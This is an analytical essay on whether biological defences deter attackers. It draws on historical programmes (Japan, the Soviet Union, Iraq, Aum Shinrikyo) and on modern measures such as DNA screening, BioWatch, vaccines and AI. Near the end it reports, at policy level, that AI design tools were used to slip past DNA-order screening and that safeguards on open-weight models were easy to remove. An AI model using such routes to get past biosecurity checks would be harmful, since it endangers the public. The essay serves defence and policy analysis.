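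Japan had less to fear from Chinese defences or retaliation than from its own weapons. During a campaign in Zhejiang province in 1942, Japanese soldiers moved into areas their own side had contaminated. According to a Japanese prisoner, more than 10,000 of them fell ill and about 1,700 died. China never had strong biological defences during the war, so nobody can say whether such defences would have changed Japan's plans.

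### The American decision of 1969

Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969 but kept the defensive one. He cited the unpredictable consequences of biological weapons, and his government said publicly that they had little military value. According to *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004), officials had also concluded that the weapons were so destructive and so easy to obtain that their spread would be a serious threat. The United States already had nuclear weapons for deterrence and mass destruction, so biological ones added too little to justify encouraging other countries to build their own.

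None of this reasoning depended on an enemy's vaccines or masks. US Army field tests in the 1950s and 1960s had shown that covert attacks on cities, subways and air bases would be easy. In the decision model, the United States held back because it had a good alternative (a high S), and it would probably have held back even against a defenceless Soviet Union.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had ended theirs. American secrecy gave them some grounds for suspicion. The army was still studying dangerous pathogens for defence, and in 1975 a congressional investigation found that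 CIA scientists had kept toxins they should have destroyed.

Disbelief was only one motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and some scientists won money for modern genetics by telling the country's leaders that it could produce new weapons. Cross and Carus find that scientific advisers, including Frederick Banting in Canada and Paul Fildes in Britain, promoted programmes in several other countries too. These advisers rarely had a clear idea of what the weapons would be used for. Better vaccines abroad are unlikely to discourage a programme that begins this way, because its founders have not yet asked whether an attack would succeed.

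However, defences did affect what Soviet scientists worked on. Alibek described efforts to create strains of plague and anthrax that antibiotics could not treat. He also wrote that the military saw new potential in smallpox after countries stopped vaccinating against it around 1980. Vaccination had not deterred the Soviet Union from developing smallpox as a weapon, since that work began decades earlier. But if Alibek was right, the vaccine had made the weapon less attractive, and the programme had to spend years looking for a way round antibiotics. This is probably the best historical evidence that biological defences influence an opponent, though in both cases they affected the choice of weapon without ending the programme.

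It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders ever planned to use most of these weapons. Cross and Carus report that too little is known about Soviet doctrine to show that the army had worked out how to use them on a battlefield. Even if the leaders had been convinced that the weapons were useless, the programme might have continued. Koblentz describes how, in May 1990, Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop its weapons research. General Yury Kalinin, who ran the organisation, got a loophole into the order that let the funding continue, then kept the order from the directors of his institutes.

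### Iraq in 1991

Iraq comes closest to a test of deterrence because it faced an enemy with some protection, had biological weapons ready, and did not use them. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out in January and February 1991. By then Iraq had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds. It also had chemical weapons, which it had used many times against Iran in the 1980s.

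Coalition soldiers had masks and protective suits, and many had antibiotics. The United States gave about 150,000 of its nearly 700,000 troops in the region at least one dose of anthrax vaccine, and gave about 8,000 a botulinum toxin vaccine. A full course of anthrax vaccine took six injections over 18 months, so very few soldiers had completed it. The troops had no vaccine against aflatoxin, and their detectors could not identify a biological attack in time for them to put on their masks. The defence was also expensive compared with the threat. Koblentz cites an American intelligence estimate that Iraq's whole biological programme cost $100–200 million. The United States later spent more than $250 million over six years on vaccinating its forces against anthrax, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members had completed the course.

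The coalition also threatened retaliation. On 9 January 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and handed him a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. Aziz read it but refused to take it. Bush warned in the letter that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields.

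The letter did not mention nuclear weapons, but Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might use them. Mauroni (2021), in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, writes that nuclear retaliation was an option under American policy at the time. But Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in their memoir that Bush had privately ruled it out, so any effect the threat had came from a bluff.

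In 1995 both Tariq Aziz and Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, told United Nations officials that fear of nuclear retaliation had kept Iraq from using its unconventional weapons in 1991. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that the threat of punishment deterred Iraq, rather than its enemies' defences. But both men were speaking four years later, and each had reasons to present Iraq's decisions in a particular light. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that Iraq had not used the weapons because its sovereignty was not in danger.

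Saddam's explanation fits what Koblentz reports about Iraq's secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. The crews had orders to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. This suggests Iraq was saving the weapons for a last resort, which never came because the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad. Iraq's opponents did not learn about the reserve until 1995, so the reserve cannot be why they stopped. Iraq also faced practical problems. Its air force could hardly fly, its warheads would probably have destroyed much of their contents on impact, and most of the agents would have acted too slowly to affect a 100-hour ground war.

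An invented example shows why it is hard to separate these influences. Suppose a successful biological attack is worth 100 to Saddam, an attempt sets him back 10 whether or not it succeeds, and losing Kuwait but staying in power is worth 20. With a 0.5 chance of success and no fear of punishment, attacking is worth 40 (0.5 × 100 − 10), so he attacks. If masks and vaccines lower his chance of success to 0.25, attacking is worth 15. If there are no masks or vaccines but he expects to lose 30 through retaliation, it is worth 10. With both the defence and the threat, it is worth −15. He holds back in all three of these cases.

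In each of the last three cases, a historian would see only that no attack took place, so even a useless deterrent could appear to have worked. If the defence lowered the attacker's chance of success only to 0.4, attacking would still be worth 30 and the defence alone would not stop him, but nobody would find this out if the threat was also in place.

Iraq's other decisions do not settle whether American threats or defences kept it from using biological weapons. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells even though Bush's letter had warned against it. This may mean that the threat was weak and that the masks and vaccines deterred a biological attack. But Saddam could also have reasonably thought that the United States would use nuclear weapons over a biological attack but not over burning oil.

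In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. Most of them had poor protection or none, and neither group could threaten retaliation on anything like the American scale. By contrast, the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had at least some protection and a strong threat of retaliation. Iran gave its soldiers more masks and antidotes as the war went on, but Iraq kept using chemical weapons until 1988. This is some evidence that moderate protection does not deter on its own, although it concerns chemical weapons, which act much faster than biological ones.

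### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people. It released what it thought were biological weapons on about a dozen occasions in the early 1990s. According to Koblentz, nobody detected these attacks until the trial of the group's leaders. None of the attacks worked, because the group had unknowingly used harmless versions of anthrax and botulinum toxin. Its anthrax came from a strain used in animal vaccines. When members sprayed it from the roof of their Tokyo building in 1993, the neighbours complained about the smell but did not fall ill.

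Japanese defences played no part in the failure of Aum's biological attacks, which they did not detect. Repeated failure did not discourage the group much. Aum also made the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. Technical difficulty, rather than a defence, seems to have caused this apparent substitution of chemical for biological weapons.

In 2001, someone posted anthrax letters to American media outlets and two senators, killing five people and infecting another 17. The anthrax was deadly, so technical failure does not explain the low toll. But a letter can expose only a limited number of people, and the sender may not have wanted mass casualties, since some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin. Doctors also gave antibiotics to thousands of people who might have inhaled the spores. This defence probably saved lives, but it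 had not deterred the attack.

The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Investigators believed that Ivins wanted to revive support for a struggling vaccine programme. If they were right, his work on a defence against anthrax gave him both access to it and a reason to use it.

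Al-Qaeda seems to have become interested in biological weapons partly because its enemies feared them. In a 1999 memo that journalists found on a computer in Kabul, its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed such weapons only after the enemy repeatedly said they were easy to make. This supports C.K.'s warning that publicity meant to deter terrorists can give them ideas. Al-Qaeda had not produced a usable biological weapon when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. Koblentz concludes that the few terrorist groups that wanted to use biological weapons on a large scale had been unable to develop them.

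### Explaining why states have held back

Cross and Carus think states have made so little use of biological weapons mainly because the weapons are not very useful in war. They take effect slowly and depend on the weather, and the small attacks on record achieved little or nothing. But part of this argument is circular, because they infer from the lack of attacks that governments saw little value in the weapons, when fear of retaliation or of failure could have produced the same record. The small size of most programmes is better evidence, because a government that expected to win wars with a weapon would probably have invested more in it.

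Koblentz considers it a myth that biological weapons lack military value, and traces the myth to the American decision in 1969. He points out that the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all planned to use them behind the front, against targets such as supply lines and command posts. The delay of several days before people fall ill matters less there, because an attacker can time the illness to coincide with an advance. Koblentz also notes that the number of states suspected of developing biological weapons rose from four in 1972 to 13 in 2002. Cross and Carus instead find that active offensive programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s and have since become much rarer. Their figures come largely from historical research, while those Koblentz cites count suspicions, which can be badly wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of a biological weapons programme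 that no longer existed.

Fear that a disease will spread back to the attacker is a good explanation for reluctance to use contagious agents, and Cross and Carus expect COVID-19 to have strengthened that fear. It does not explain why states have avoided anthrax, which is not contagious, or why Iraq held back in 1991, when its weapons contained anthrax and other non-contagious agents only.

Others, such as Michelle Bentley in *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2024), stress the taboo against deliberately spreading disease. The secrecy of most programmes suggests governments care about being caught. But the Soviet Union ran its largest programme after signing the convention, so the taboo did not prevent development even if it made use less likely. Cross and Carus think states accepted the ban largely because they did not want the weapons. They add that recent challenges to the ban have not led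 to more programmes.

The threat of retaliation probably helps deter biological attacks on strong states. Britain, France and the United States all gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence, and nobody has launched a large biological attack on a nuclear-armed state. But most countries without nuclear weapons have not suffered such an attack either, so the threat of retaliation cannot be the only reason these attacks are rare.

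Defence has the least support of these explanations. Cross and Carus identify three main influences on the decision to start a programme: the expected usefulness of the weapons, bureaucratic interests, and threats at home or abroad. They do not treat an enemy's defences as a separate influence, though defences could reduce the weapons' expected usefulness, as smallpox vaccination seems to have done. But for most of the past century, few countries could detect an anthrax attack or protect their civilians from one, so their defences can hardly explain why attackers left them alone.

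Different states can also have had different reasons among these, as can the same state at different times. Historians have too few records of what leaders thought to judge reliably how much each reason mattered. Cross and Carus acknowledge that in most cases nobody knows precisely why a programme began. They do not know, for example, whether Poland started its programme in the 1930s in response to a suspected Soviet one or to resist an occupying army.

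### What is known about current programmes

The State Department's April 2025 report on arms control compliance includes findings on biological weapons for China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (State Department, 2025). As Cross and Carus summarise them, the United States believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and that Iran still intends to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes. On China, the United States says only that the country's activities raise concerns about compliance.

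The report's finding on North Korea is unusually firm. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes it as describing a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, and says that the country has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. But governments can state firm conclusions without publishing evidence that proves them. In 2005, the State Department accused Russia of running an offensive programme, citing its reluctance to share information and the influential jobs that former Soviet weapons officials still held (Arms Control Association, 2005). These facts are suspicious, but they don't show that anyone was making weapons.

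The Washington Times (2025) reports that the State Department described continuing Chinese military research on biology and toxins, some of it using AI. The 2024 edition of the department's report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, mentioned marine toxins with both civilian and military uses. Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, note that the United States believes China had an offensive programme from the 1960s until at least the late 1980s, but has not said that it has one now. They find little reliable public evidence either way. Chinese officers wrote openly about the military promise of biotechnology until about 2020, and Mauroni and Cross worry that the later silence means the work has become secret. The silence could also mean that the officers lost interest or that COVID-19 made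 the subject embarrassing.

Russia still makes the accusations it made in 2022. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister complained that the United States and Ukraine had not answered questions about laboratories in Ukraine. According to the article, Tulsi Gabbard, the departing American director of national intelligence, released material in June 2026 describing about 40 American laboratories there that had studied pathogens. Such research is common in public health and does not show that anyone was developing weapons. In March 2022 the United Nations said it had no data showing a violation by the United States or Ukraine, and in November 2022 the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.

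There is no trusted body to settle these disputes. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calls the Biological Weapons Convention "incapable of dealing with suspicions" about its most powerful members. National intelligence services have also been poor at judging foreign programmes. Cross and Carus note that the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons in the Second World War and had almost no idea of the extent of Japan's. The United States later greatly underestimated the Soviet programme. Intelligence services that have such trouble finding out whether a programme exists will have even more trouble learning what its planners think of foreign vaccines.

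### Koblentz's case and Mauroni's doubts

Koblentz argues that biological weapons weaken deterrence because many states and some groups could acquire them and an attacker may hope to stay anonymous. Someone could also stage an attack to start a war between two other countries. Governments that do not trust deterrence may strike first. The United States did so in 1998, when it fired missiles at a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that officials linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda.

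Biological weapons are also poor deterrents. Their effects are hard to predict, and a state that describes its weapons to frighten an enemy helps that enemy prepare vaccines and treatments. Keeping the weapons secret does not deter the enemy either. Koblentz cites reports that North Korea behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully, and North Korea then became more cautious.

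The political scientist Susan Martin argues that biological weapons could let small states deter great powers much as nuclear weapons do. Koblentz replies that an enemy can reduce the damage from a biological attack but not from a nuclear one. He thinks a state may doubt that it could retaliate effectively with disease if its enemy merely has defences available. Striking first is easier, because the attacker can choose the agent, the weather and the moment when its enemy is least prepared. Defences may therefore discourage biological retaliation more than they discourage a surprise attack, which is partly why a state that builds them can alarm a rival.

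Koblentz sees some deterrent value in vaccine stockpiles, even though no country could vaccinate everyone against every agent. Al Mauroni, a longtime American specialist in defence against biological weapons, is more sceptical. In 2021 he argued that the United States had too many unprotected cities, and faced too many possible agents, to convince an enemy that any biological attack would fail. He also disputed Parthemore and Weber's favourite example, saying that Able Response had improved South Korea's disease surveillance but was not a programme of deterrence by denial. He wanted to keep the threat of punishment as the main deterrent, and thought it could work on terrorist groups as well as states.

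Mauroni holds denial to too high a standard, because to be deterred, an attacker only has to believe that the best available attack is not worth trying. But a determined state can still look for a combination of agent and target that the defender has overlooked.

By June 2025 Mauroni had also lost confidence in punishment, at least against China. He and Glenn Cross argue that the United States would not use nuclear weapons over a biological attack that caused few American casualties, and that China would not fear a few more conventional strikes if it was already fighting over Taiwan. They expect denial to fail as well, because the United States is cutting its health security programmes and its partners in the region are poorly prepared. Their objection to denial is more hopeful than Mauroni's in 2021, since governments can restore funding more easily than they can defend every city against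 every agent.

Cross's two articles from 2025 agree that large biological attacks are unlikely and that small or covert ones are the greater concern, but they seem to conflict on how useful the weapons are in war. With Mauroni, he warns that they might give China an edge in an invasion of Taiwan, while with Carus he argues that they have little military value and are unlikely to start an arms race. Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote* gives a recent example of a small attack, reporting that European governments confirmed in February 2026 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin, in what it calls a state-sponsored assassination. Vaccine stockpiles and disease surveillance would do almost nothing to stop a poisoning like this, so they give a government no reason to expect one to fail.

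## How much biological defence can deny an attacker

Biological defences were weak for most of the past century, so we cannot tell from history what strong ones would do. Today companies can screen DNA orders, laboratories can find a virus in sewage, and scientists can design a vaccine within days of reading a virus's genes. How far these defences lower an attacker's chance of success depends on how well each one works, which researchers have measured less often than one might expect.

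### Where biology favours the attacker

In August 2025 Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND asked whether biology favours attackers or defenders. They described five general differences between the two sides, which Turner (2025) summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Four of them favour the attacker. A pathogen multiplies by itself once released, whereas people have to discover, test, make and deliver each vaccine. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions. The attacker can choose the time, the place and any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens. The attacker can also keep trying after repeated failures, and a single pathogen that gets through could cause a catastrophe.

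The fifth difference favours defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. This advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper. The RAND researchers nonetheless conclude that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage. As their subtitle, *Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries*, indicates, they compare the two sides in general terms. Their conclusion therefore depends on how they weigh each difference, and it does not distinguish a state from a lone attacker.

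The difference in cost between attack and defence is less discouraging than it looks, because attackers also pay for failed attempts, and vaccines and sensors work against natural outbreaks too. *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a new influenza or coronavirus pandemic has roughly a 50% chance of occurring within 25 years. COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate quoted in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). If the next pandemic is as expensive, the expected loss is about $276 billion a year, which would justify a great deal of spending on defence even if nobody ever planned an attack.

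Failure matters most when the defender has only one barrier. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra recommends creating "friction along the entire pathway" to an attack. Suppose a small group must get past five independent barriers and has a 70% chance at each. It would get past all five only about 17% of the time. A state with a 95% chance at each barrier would still succeed about 77% of the time, so the same defences could stop most small groups but few states.

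### Why time decides the outcome

While an outbreak doubles at a steady rate, the number of cases grows over t days by a factor of

2^(t/d)

where d is the number of days it takes to double. If cases double every five days and a government acts thirty days later than it could have, the delay allows six doublings, and there are 2^6 = 64 times as many cases. An outbreak of 100 people, whose contacts a city's health workers could trace one by one, has become an outbreak of 6,400.

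A monitoring system ten times as sensitive can detect an outbreak when it is a tenth of the size, which in this example is about 17 days earlier. Officials lose that whole advantage if they then spend 17 days checking the result and deciding what to do.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants the world to be able to produce a new vaccine in 100 days. If cases doubled every five days, they could in principle grow a millionfold in that time. Growth would slow as the virus ran out of people to infect, but by then an attacker who wanted a large epidemic would have caused one. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 30 days, cases would grow only tenfold in 100 days. A vaccine can therefore contain an outbreak only if something else slows the disease first.

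Delay matters less with anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, so the number of people at risk stops growing soon after the release. Delay still leads to more deaths, because antibiotics work best before people fall ill.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Good screening would stop some attackers before they had anything to release. But in a 2023 test that MIT researchers ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus.

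AI has since exposed another weakness. The Washington Times reported in October 2025 that a Microsoft team had used open-source AI protein design tools to get past screening software, and had then helped fix the software. According to the team, the improved version caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to work. The bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the fix will be enough. He and his colleagues ask whether it is easier for AI to design a new harmful function or to recognise one that nobody has seen before.

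Even perfect screening software stops orders only at the companies that use it. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would require federally funded institutions to buy from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Sharing matters because an attacker may spread purchases over several companies. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, signals that look ambiguous separately can form a recognisable pattern when analysed together. An attacker who knows this has to worry about being caught as well as being refused, unless the attacker is a state that can make its own DNA.

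### BioWatch and other monitoring

The United States set up BioWatch in 2003, after the anthrax letters, to detect pathogens in the air of its cities. Its devices draw air through filters, which technicians collect and take to a laboratory, so a result can take a day and a half. A 2021 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch*, found that BioWatch was not the nationwide warning system that DHS described. According to HSToday's *OIG BioWatch Gaps Leave the U.S. at Risk of a Bioterrorism Attack*, the program had equipment in only 22 of the 50 states, and DHS had not reconsidered the locations since 2003.

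WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk* reports that BioWatch could detect only 6 of the 14 agents that the government knew to be threats. Devices failed to collect a sample 906 times because they had lost power, sometimes because somebody had unplugged them, and another 13 times because of vandalism, tampering or theft. By 2014, BioWatch had also raised about 150 alarms, none caused by an attack. Officials who have seen only false alarms may take longer to act on a real one.

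GAO's *Biodefense*, a 2021 study by Congress's auditors, describes DHS's difficulty in replacing BioWatch. One planned successor, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, used sensors that could not tell dangerous agents from pollen or dust. In tests, the technology detected material simulating smallpox and other deadly viruses in 8 of 168 attempts, or less than 5%, according to HSToday.

BioWatch was still running in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025 (DHS, *CWMD 2025 Statistics*). In September 2026 DHS officials promised "large investments" in monitoring and said that about 16 detection technologies were being tested in New York's subway (FedScoop, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, 2026). DHS is also offering prizes totalling up to $999,990 for AI that can identify threats from the genetic material in environmental samples (ExecutiveGov, *DHS S&T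 Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments*, 2026). These plans may produce a much better system, but attackers can currently read about BioWatch's failures in public documents, so it is most likely to deter people who have heard of the detectors but not of the audits.

For contagious diseases, testing people and sewage looks more promising than testing air. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an American programme that tested arriving air passengers found one coronavirus variant 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. If cases double every five days, they double nearly nine times in that period, but the laboratories had the advantage of already knowing which virus to look for.

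To find an unknown pathogen, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and work out what does not belong there. A "silent" pathogen is one that infects much of the population before anybody has visible symptoms. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that detecting one would take 145 billion short genetic readings a day from wastewater at ten major airports, and 16 million longer readings a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would catch a silent pathogen in time.

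### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines are the best-measured biological defence. In trials, the first mRNA vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic COVID-19. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines saved between 14 and 20 million lives in their first year of use. But the disease had killed more than a million people before vaccination began, so an attacker who wanted that many deaths would have succeeded despite the fastest vaccine development in history.

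The next vaccine may not come as quickly. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, as Graham and colleagues note. The department said that these vaccines failed to protect against upper respiratory infections and that it would favour other kinds, such as vaccines made from whole viruses. mRNA has a great advantage in an emergency because manufacturers can adapt the same process to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence. The decision has probably made the American response to a new pathogen slower, and the department announced it in a press release available to any foreign government.

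Drugs are most useful against diseases that doctors can already treat. Many antibiotics work against a range of bacteria, although Soviet scientists tried to make bacteria that resist them. Doctors have far fewer drugs that work against a range of viruses.

### Masks, clean air and recovery

Masks and air filters could slow an outbreak during the months before a vaccine arrives. For a "fast" scenario, in which a lethal airborne disease spreads quickly between people, Patel and colleagues recommend having enough reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters for all workers in vital services such as water, electricity and health care. They also recommend equipping vital workplaces to clean the air at a rate equivalent to 2.5 complete air changes an hour.

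In a room where ordinary ventilation changes the air once an hour, adding 2.5 changes an hour would reduce the steady concentration of floating virus to 1/3.5 of its earlier level, a drop of about 71%. This assumes that the air mixes evenly, so it overstates the benefit to someone standing next to a person who is coughing. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted rubber mask of this type reduces the amount of contaminant the wearer breathes in to a tenth.

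The effect on a whole population can be much smaller. In a large trial in Bangladesh during the pandemic, a campaign raised proper mask-wearing in villages from about 13% of people to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Those villagers had cloth and surgical masks, which filter less well than rubber ones, and most people still did not wear them. Patel and colleagues assume that officials act swiftly and the public widely complies, to find out whether the equipment could be good enough. They conclude that it plausibly could, but an attacker will also consider whether people would use it.

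Several moderate measures can together stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Masks cut this by 40%, clean air by 30% and isolation of the sick by 30%. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.88 new ones. An outbreak that starts with 100 new cases per round of infection falls to about 28 after ten rounds. Without isolation, each case leads to 1.26 new ones, and the outbreak grows to about 1,000 new cases per round over the same period. An attacker deciding whether to release a contagious pathogen would want to know whether the defender can keep each case from causing more than one new one, which may depend on a fairly small change in public behaviour.

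COVID-19 let potential attackers observe how societies cope with a pandemic. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) compares it to the tests in which banks hire experts to break into their computers, and concludes that society failed. Any government or armed group could see how long countries took to respond and how much their citizens argued about masks, but also that factories, farms and power stations mostly kept running. The pandemic therefore gave attackers little reason to think that defences would prevent mass death, but more reason to think that modern economies would keep going.

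Recovery from some threats may be impossible. Against a "saturating" pathogen, which multiplies and persists in the environment, Patel and colleagues suggest shelters with filtered air and fully enclosed suits, but say researchers still have to build prototypes and answer basic questions. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) examines a hypothetical organism built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might not recognise it, and most medicines might not work against it. Nobody has made one, and RAND considers prevention the only reliable defence.

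### Defences against many pathogens at once

BioWatch's short list of agents shows the weakness of narrow defences. If 14 agents would all do the same damage and a defence stops 6 of them completely, an attacker who chooses at random, without knowing which ones are covered, has a 57% chance of picking one that gets through. An attacker who has seen the list can be certain of getting through by choosing one of the other 8, so the defender has a good reason to keep the list secret.

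If the defender instead has air filters that reduce the damage from each of the 14 agents by 60%, the attacker can expect 40% of the full damage whether or not the filters are secret. The defender can publish test results without helping an attacker, and potential attackers may learn from them that an attack is less worthwhile. Defences like this avoid most of the conflict between showing a defence and hiding it.

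Broad defences have limits too. A filter does nothing against an agent in food, and vaccines and masks for people do not protect livestock or crops. A vaccine designed for one virus will usually protect people from it better than any general measure. Sensors that look for anything unusual may miss particular kinds of genetic change. A sensible defender would use broad measures to slow an outbreak until a specific vaccine or drug can end it.

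### What AI changes

The best direct test of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory is a randomised trial published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. One group could use the AI models available at the time, while the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the central sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling.

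The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists over one summer. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models or attackers who already have training. Guerra says getting information from a model is one small step in a long process, and that testing the risk from beginning to end is very hard. Cross and Carus accept that AI can lower some barriers but think testing and delivery remain the main ones.

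Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened the safeguards on some models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that the company does not offer protein design and other research biology for general use in its most capable model. Anthropic warned that without robust safety measures such abilities could help people develop biological weapons. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

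Safeguards on one company's model do little if attackers can use another. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, and found them comparable in ability to the leading models. Removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Specialised tools for biological design raise a similar problem. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail and rated 13 as "red", meaning a high priority for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest were fully open source.

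AI design tools still have technical limits. A March 2025 National Academies report, quoted in War on the Rocks, concluded that AI systems lacked the understanding of biology needed to design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. Developers had also excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a leading model. In September 2025, however, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that related models had designed working viruses that infect only bacteria. These viruses are far from a human pathogen, but the report's conclusion may not stay true for long.

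AI may add as much risk by increasing the number of people who attempt an attack as by improving their chances of success. RAND's researchers include motivation among the barriers that AI could lower. If AI doubled each attacker's chance of success and tripled the number of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks would rise sixfold. A defence would then have to become six times as effective to keep the expected harm where it was.

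AI could help defenders notice unusual patterns in scattered health records, design drugs and vaccines, and tell whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists all of these uses. Faster design will save limited time, because design did not hold up the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genes in January 2020, and spent most of the rest of the year on testing and manufacture. Using AI to find an outbreak three weeks earlier would therefore probably help more than using it to design a vaccine in an hour.

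Attackers can use a new tool as soon as they get it, whereas a health department has to buy it, train staff and persuade hospitals to share data. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attack, three of them meant to deter through early warning, attribution and rapid response. It warns that some will take years to build and test, and that several will work less well if the United States acts alone.

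### The Belfer Center's case for resilience

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, make the most ambitious recent case that such defences can deter attackers. They think punishment alone is too weak because the attacker may be hard to identify, have no state backing or accept unusual risks.

Some analysts think denial is insufficient because the means of attack are spreading beyond state programmes, and governments cannot simply restrict technologies that medicine and the economy depend on. Like the RAND asymmetry study, they stress that pathogens copy themselves while defenders work slowly and at great expense.

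They propose replacing the older approaches with "deterrence by resilience", which combines action at six stages. The table lists some of their main proposals and the part of the attacker's calculation in the decision model that each would affect.

| Stage | Some of the proposals | Effect on the attacker's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Safety tests for advanced AI models, controls on sensitive biological data, compulsory screening of DNA orders | Lower chance of success, higher cost of trying |
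| Detection | National monitoring of wastewater and genetic samples, with a fund that releases emergency money automatically | Less damage |
| Attribution | A permanent service to recognise engineered pathogens and trace their origin | Higher chance of punishment |
| Readiness | A reserve of companies that agree in advance to provide laboratories, computing and factories | Less damage |
| Response | Hospitals ready to start clinical trials, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses | Less damage |
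| Long-term resilience | Emergency field teams, a national institute for AI and biological data, more medicines made in the United States | Less damage and a shorter disruption |

Many of these ideas are practical. The reserve of companies, for example, copies an arrangement under which American airlines lend their aircraft to the military in an emergency. The proposals for clinical trials would speed up the part of vaccine development that AI design does not. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want talks with China on reducing biological risks, which could ease some of the suspicion that one country's defences arouse in another.

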